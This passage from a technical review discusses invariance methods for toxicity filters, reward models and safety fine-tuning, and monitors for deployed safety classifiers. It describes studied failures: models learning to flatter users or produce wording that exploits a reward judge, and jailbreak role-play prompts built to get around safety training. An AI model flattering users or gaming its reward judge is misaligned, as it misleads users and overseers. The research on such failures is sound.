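The table can also be read less favourably, though Zheng and colleagues don't discuss this. Always predicting a 50% chance of toxicity gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on any dataset. On personification, ERM did worse than this constant prediction, and the best invariant classifier only matched it. The improvement may mean that the classifier became less confident without getting better at telling toxic remarks from clean ones.

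An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 30% of the texts are toxic, and a classifier gives every text a 5% chance of being toxic. Its loss is 0.93 and its calibration error is 0.25. Multiplying its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), by a quarter turns each 5% into about 32%. The loss falls to 0.61 and the calibration error to about 0.02, but the classifier still flags nothing, so its F1 is still zero.

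Several details of the experiment fit this reading. F1 rose by only 0.04, while its standard deviation across the five runs was 0.11. A spread this wide would be expected if many predictions were close to the 50% threshold, where small differences between runs change which texts the classifier flags. Zheng and colleagues also say they reported loss instead of accuracy because accuracy was similar across settings. If accuracy hardly changed, most of the fall in calibration error must have come from lower confidence.

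A possible mechanism, based on the analysis by Wang and colleagues, is that a penalty poorly matched to the features that really vary between environments also weakens useful features. In their experiments, this weakening began at lower penalty strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. As all the weights shrink, the probabilities move towards 50%.

The same doubt applies to a comparison of individual prompts. Zheng and colleagues plotted the loss for each of the 200 personification prompts and found that it varied much more for ERM than for the best invariant classifier. They present the steadier line as a sign of robustness, but a classifier that always predicts 50% would have a perfectly flat line. Some of ERM's variation must also be due to chance, since each prompt had at most five texts.

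Detection may still have improved. A classifier can reach a loss of 0.69 by being confidently right about many texts and confidently wrong about a few, and an F1 above zero means that this one did flag some toxic remarks. The split by identity mentions is better evidence of a real gain. Its F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.22, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, while the random split, which could have benefited equally from the oracle, reached only 0.15. But an F1 of 0.22 means that the classifier either misses at least 78% of toxic remarks or is wrong about at least 78% of those it flags. AUC would have helped to distinguish better detection from lower confidence, because uniformly lower confidence doesn't change how a classifier ranks the texts.

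### What else the labels could have done

Zheng and colleagues tuned ERM on ordinary validation data from CivilComments and reused those settings for the invariant classifiers. They then chose β for the invariant classifiers on personification remarks, using the GPT-3 labels. ERM's tuning made no comparable use of these labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against comparing oracle results with baselines tuned without an oracle, and they don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods.

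The simplest fair baseline would have been a recalibrated ERM classifier. Temperature scaling multiplies a classifier's log-odds by a single positive number, as in the invented example, chosen to give the lowest loss on some labelled texts. Guo and colleagues note that these can be the same texts used to choose other settings, provided they come from the same distribution as the test data. The oracle half of the personification set meets that condition.

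Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this adjustment never changes which label the classifier predicts, so accuracy stays the same. As the multiplier approaches zero, every prediction approaches 50%, so the best multiplier can't leave the loss above 0.693 on the texts used to choose it, however bad the original classifier was. Because only one number is fitted, the loss on the other half should be close to that limit or below it. A recalibrated ERM classifier would therefore probably have matched the headline result of 0.69 without any environments.

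The owner could also use the labels to improve detection. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that anyone with such labels should use them to find a better model, not just to tune one. They trained BERT on CivilComments with ERM, then retrained only its final layer on a small labelled set with equal numbers of each combination of toxicity and identity mention. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

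In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Feder and his co-authors had already found that recalibration could help on this dataset. Adjusting the outputs of an ERM-trained BERT raised its average accuracy across groups from about 64% to 77%, and a version that targeted the worst-calibrated group reached 79%. Unlike temperature scaling, their adjustment could change the classifier's decisions. In both studies the new labels came from CivilComments, so the gains might be smaller on GPT-3's remarks.

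### From classifier scores to filtered text

These scores all describe classifiers, and Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how much toxic text remained after filtering. Lower loss doesn't guarantee cleaner output. In the invented example, a filter could accept each text with a probability equal to the classifier's estimate that the text is clean. It would accept 95% of the texts before the adjustment and about 68% after it. Because the filter treats toxic and clean texts alike, 30% of the accepted texts would be toxic in both cases. The owner would pay for more rejected text with no benefit to users.

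Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is "no turnkey solution" for choosing an invariance method or its settings, and that real use will require further research on that choice. They acknowledge the computation that filtering requires, and describe a classifier that works on any distribution of text as an open problem that they didn't set out to solve. They also warn that someone could use the same filter to select toxic text, and that if toxicity is correlated with social biases, filtering could further reduce the diversity of a language model's output.

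## Carrying invariance from the filter to the language model's training

Because filtering uses computation on replies it rejects, Zheng and colleagues suggest applying invariance to the design of language models themselves, though they don't say how. Later researchers have tried several versions of the idea, mostly to address the known flaws of reward models rather than to continue the 2023 paper.

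### From classifier to reward model

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If r(h, x) is the score of response x to prompt h, the usual assumption is:

probability that people prefer x₁ to x₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(r(h, x₂) − r(h, x₁)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then adjusts the language model to raise its average reward minus κ times a measure of how far it is from the original model.

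The reward model therefore does during training what the filter's classifier does during use. The optimal language model under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to p_h(x) · exp(r(h, x)/κ). If the reward is κ times the logarithm of p_θ(y=0|x), this becomes p_h(x) p_θ(y=0|x), the same distribution the filter produces.

Training can also amplify a classifier's mistakes. If the reward is just the logarithm of p_θ(y=0|x) and κ is 0.1, the formula raises the classifier's estimate to the tenth power. If the classifier rates one response 90% likely to be clean and another 50% likely, training multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second by 357, whereas filtering multiplies it by 1.8.

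Reward models learn shortcuts too. If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the language model trained on it learns to be wordy. If the labels are correct, enough data would expose a shortcut. But if people really do favour answers that flatter them, more data only confirms the pattern, so somebody has to decide that flattery shouldn't count.

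### Rewards that ignore length and flattery

In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed a reward model with counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing an irrelevant feature of a response, such as its length, should not change its reward. Checking this directly would require, for example, a 50-word version of a 100-word response that was otherwise the same, and such pairs rarely exist. The method instead enforces a weaker condition, that rewards should be statistically independent of the feature. It sorts responses into bins, for example by length, and adds an MMD penalty on differences between the bins. The bins act as environments, and MMD is one of the penalties that Zheng and colleagues tried on their classifier.

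Long answers may be better on average, in which case full independence would remove useful information. A second, "conditional" version therefore compares preferred responses only with other preferred ones, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

To test for flattery, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20%. They trained Meta's open Llama-3 8B model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of prompts had the phrase in all 50 responses. That share fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

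This measure can exaggerate the improvement, because a prompt no longer counts if even one of its 50 responses omits the phrase. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a result of 19.78% would mean that about 97% of responses still contained it. The user in these prompts also suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The test shows that the verbal habit weakened, but it doesn't measure whether the model would endorse a user's mistake.

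Another experiment used collections of reviews altered so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept. When the concept was price in Yelp reviews, the conditional version cut a bias score from 18.88 to 0.52, where zero is ideal, and raised accuracy on the reviews that mentioned price from 71.47% to 99.04%. It also reduced bias on film reviews, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional version raised that accuracy to 88.0% but removed less of the bias. It also did better on a measure of demographic discrimination, lowering the average score from 0.121 to 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional version. A developer would need some way to choose between the two versions, much as Zheng and colleagues needed a way to choose β.

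A later test by another group found smaller gains. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on BERT's representations and varied how often the shortcut held in the test data. The causal-rewards penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 0.47 to 0.54 for flattery and from 0.31 to 0.34 for concepts in shoe reviews. Random rewards scored 0.49 on both.

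Ng and colleagues reached 0.63 and 0.60 with their method. It splits a text's representation into a part that is allowed to depend on the shortcut and a part that is not, then trains the reward model on the second part alone. On the shoe reviews, though, a reward model trained on both parts reached 0.55. Most of the gain over the ordinary model's 0.31 therefore seems to come from the new representation rather than from discarding the shortcut.

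### Matching answers to paired prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues apply invariance to the language model's answers and leave the reward model unchanged. They cite the causal-rewards work as an earlier approach. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race (black or white) or gender (female or male). An AI reviewer judged that the difference should not affect the answer in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and the main experiments used those pairs for training.

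They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the language model generated a group of 16 responses, and the reward model scored them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. In a group of three, scores of 1, 2 and 3 would become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so would scores of 11, 12 and 13. Adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt therefore has no effect on training.

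That removes only part of the bias. When Demir and colleagues scored identical responses under both prompts of a pair, the response scored higher under the white version of the prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8%. Much of this difference was a constant bonus, which GRPO cancels. But responses also scored slightly higher under the prompt that had produced them, so training rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to each group. Plain GRPO made the answers more helpful according to the reward model, but it also widened the gap between groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

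One remedy penalizes half the squared difference between the average rewards for the two prompts. With two environments, this is the V-REx penalty up to a constant factor. But a reward model's scores under different prompts may not share a scale, so a refined version swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the responses and compares both sets under the same prompt. Three AI judges of open-ended answers gave the refined version the highest scores, and its rewards stayed close to those of plain GRPO. All the remedies tested slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it.

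Another remedy matched the model's word-by-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly in free text. For example, the model described a female change management executive as responsible for gender inclusion, but gave a general description of the job for a male executive.

### A reference that the penalty cannot lower

Matching rewards across a pair of prompts raises the worse result but also lowers the better one. In a race or gender pair, neither prompt is a better standard than the other. But in safety training, a simple rule can check the answers to some prompts, while others need a fallible judge. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) introduces Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) for this situation. It cites Zheng and colleagues as earlier work on invariance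 with reliable labels.

AIR treats different phrasings of one intent as environments. The same harmful request might appear as a multiple-choice question and inside a role-play designed to get around the model's safety training. A program can mark the multiple-choice answer, but another language model has to judge the role-play response. This gives a cleaner comparison than dividing comments by date or by EVIAN, because the request is the same in every environment.

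V-REx is risky here because it can equalize two losses by making the better one worse. Suppose the loss is higher on the open-ended prompts than on the checkable ones, called anchors. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty, some small change to the model lowers the V-REx objective by making the anchor answers worse without improving the open-ended ones. The exception is when the gradients of the two losses lie along exactly the same line. The proof doesn't show that a particular training run will make such a change.

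AIR replaces the penalty with (R_o − τ)², where τ is the current value of R_a. AIR treats τ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the penalty's gradient comes only from the open-ended answers. τ still changes between steps because the main GRPO training continues to change the anchor answers.

If the open-ended answers score better than the anchor answers, AIR penalizes them, because an unusually high score from an unreliable judge may mean that the model has learned to exploit the judge's flaws. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry". Both GRPO and AIR learned to satisfy the rule, but only AIR's answers also scored well with a stricter judge. AIR would also penalize open-ended answers that really were better than the anchor answers.

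The main experiment trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. The dilemmas came from a dataset that Nino Scherrer built with Shi, Feder and Blei, who also worked on the 2023 paper. Wang and colleagues used different models and procedures to write the phrasings for the test on unfamiliar prompts. The table gives the share of single safety prompts each model handled correctly, then the share of intents it handled correctly in every phrasing.

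| Training | Safety, single prompts | Safety, every phrasing | Moral, every phrasing | Maths, every phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.04% | 13.73% | 14.71% | 40.71% |
| GRPO + V-REx | 62.25% | 8.82% | 3.68% | 42.48% |
| GRPO + AIR | 88.24% | 60.78% | 47.79% | 61.06% |

The safety figures are consistent with a test of 102 intents, each phrased four ways. If that was the test, GRPO failed on 110 of 408 prompts, and these failures were spread over 88 intents, so it handled only 14 intents correctly in every phrasing. AIR did so for 62 intents and V-REx for 9. AIR's advantage is far too large to be chance, but the difference of five intents between GRPO and V-REx could be.

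V-REx appeared to do more damage on familiar safety prompts, where the share fell from 71.15% to 35.40%. The results for GRPO and AIR correspond to whole numbers out of 104 intents, but 35.40% does not, so it may be an average over several runs. These scores combine anchors with open-ended prompts, so they don't directly confirm that the anchor answers got worse. V-REx had little effect on mathematics, where a program can check most answers. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their explanation.

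The safety requests were all harmful, so the safety score doesn't measure how often the model would refuse a harmless one. AIR also needs a checkable version of each intent, which is easier to write for a request with an obviously safe answer than for a remark whose toxicity depends on tone.

### Monitoring a filter in use

An owner who keeps a filter can at least try to detect when its inputs change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) tests a monitor that needs no labels. The monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from when it was first deployed. For every possible cutoff, it finds the share of scores below that cutoff in each set, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the shares is too big. If 80% of the old scores were below 0.1 and only 50% of the new ones are, the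 largest difference is at least 0.3.

Leong ran the monitor 800 times across four classifiers and five kinds of shift. It gave a valid detection in 694 runs (86.8%), where it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream with no shift. With the smaller window, valid alarms came about 40 prompts after the shift on average. The other 106 runs failed because the monitor raised a false alarm before the shift, on the matching stream, or both, not because it missed a shift.

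The test was easier than the problem that Zheng and colleagues describe. The monitor detects a change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy, and each stream changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed sharply. In a simulation where only some of the new traffic was shifted, the shifted share had to be at least 20% for the monitor to detect the change 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected a shifted share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts.

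After an alarm, the system tries to correct for the shift with conformal prediction. The classifier gives a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and it abstains if the set contains both labels or neither. To adapt the sets to new traffic, the system gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new prompts. It estimates the weights by training a simple model on the classifier's internal features to tell old prompts from new ones.

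This correction failed for three of the four classifiers, on all three kinds of shift Leong tried. With hundreds or thousands of features, the simple model could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight and the weights were useless. For Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, the share of sets containing the right label fell from 89% to 17.5% on paraphrased harmful prompts, and the correction recovered only 1.5 percentage points. The exception was a classifier based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, for which the correction raised the share from 39.5% to 78.5% on the same shift.

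Reducing the features to 32 dimensions helped two of the three failing classifiers on public jailbreak prompts, which people had written to get around a model's safety training. The share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma. Leong didn't test this on the other kinds of shift.

False alarms are another problem for a public chatbot with many users. When Leong tested the DeBERTa classifier on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong advises setting the alarm threshold using representative traffic, which requires samples from deployment but no labels.
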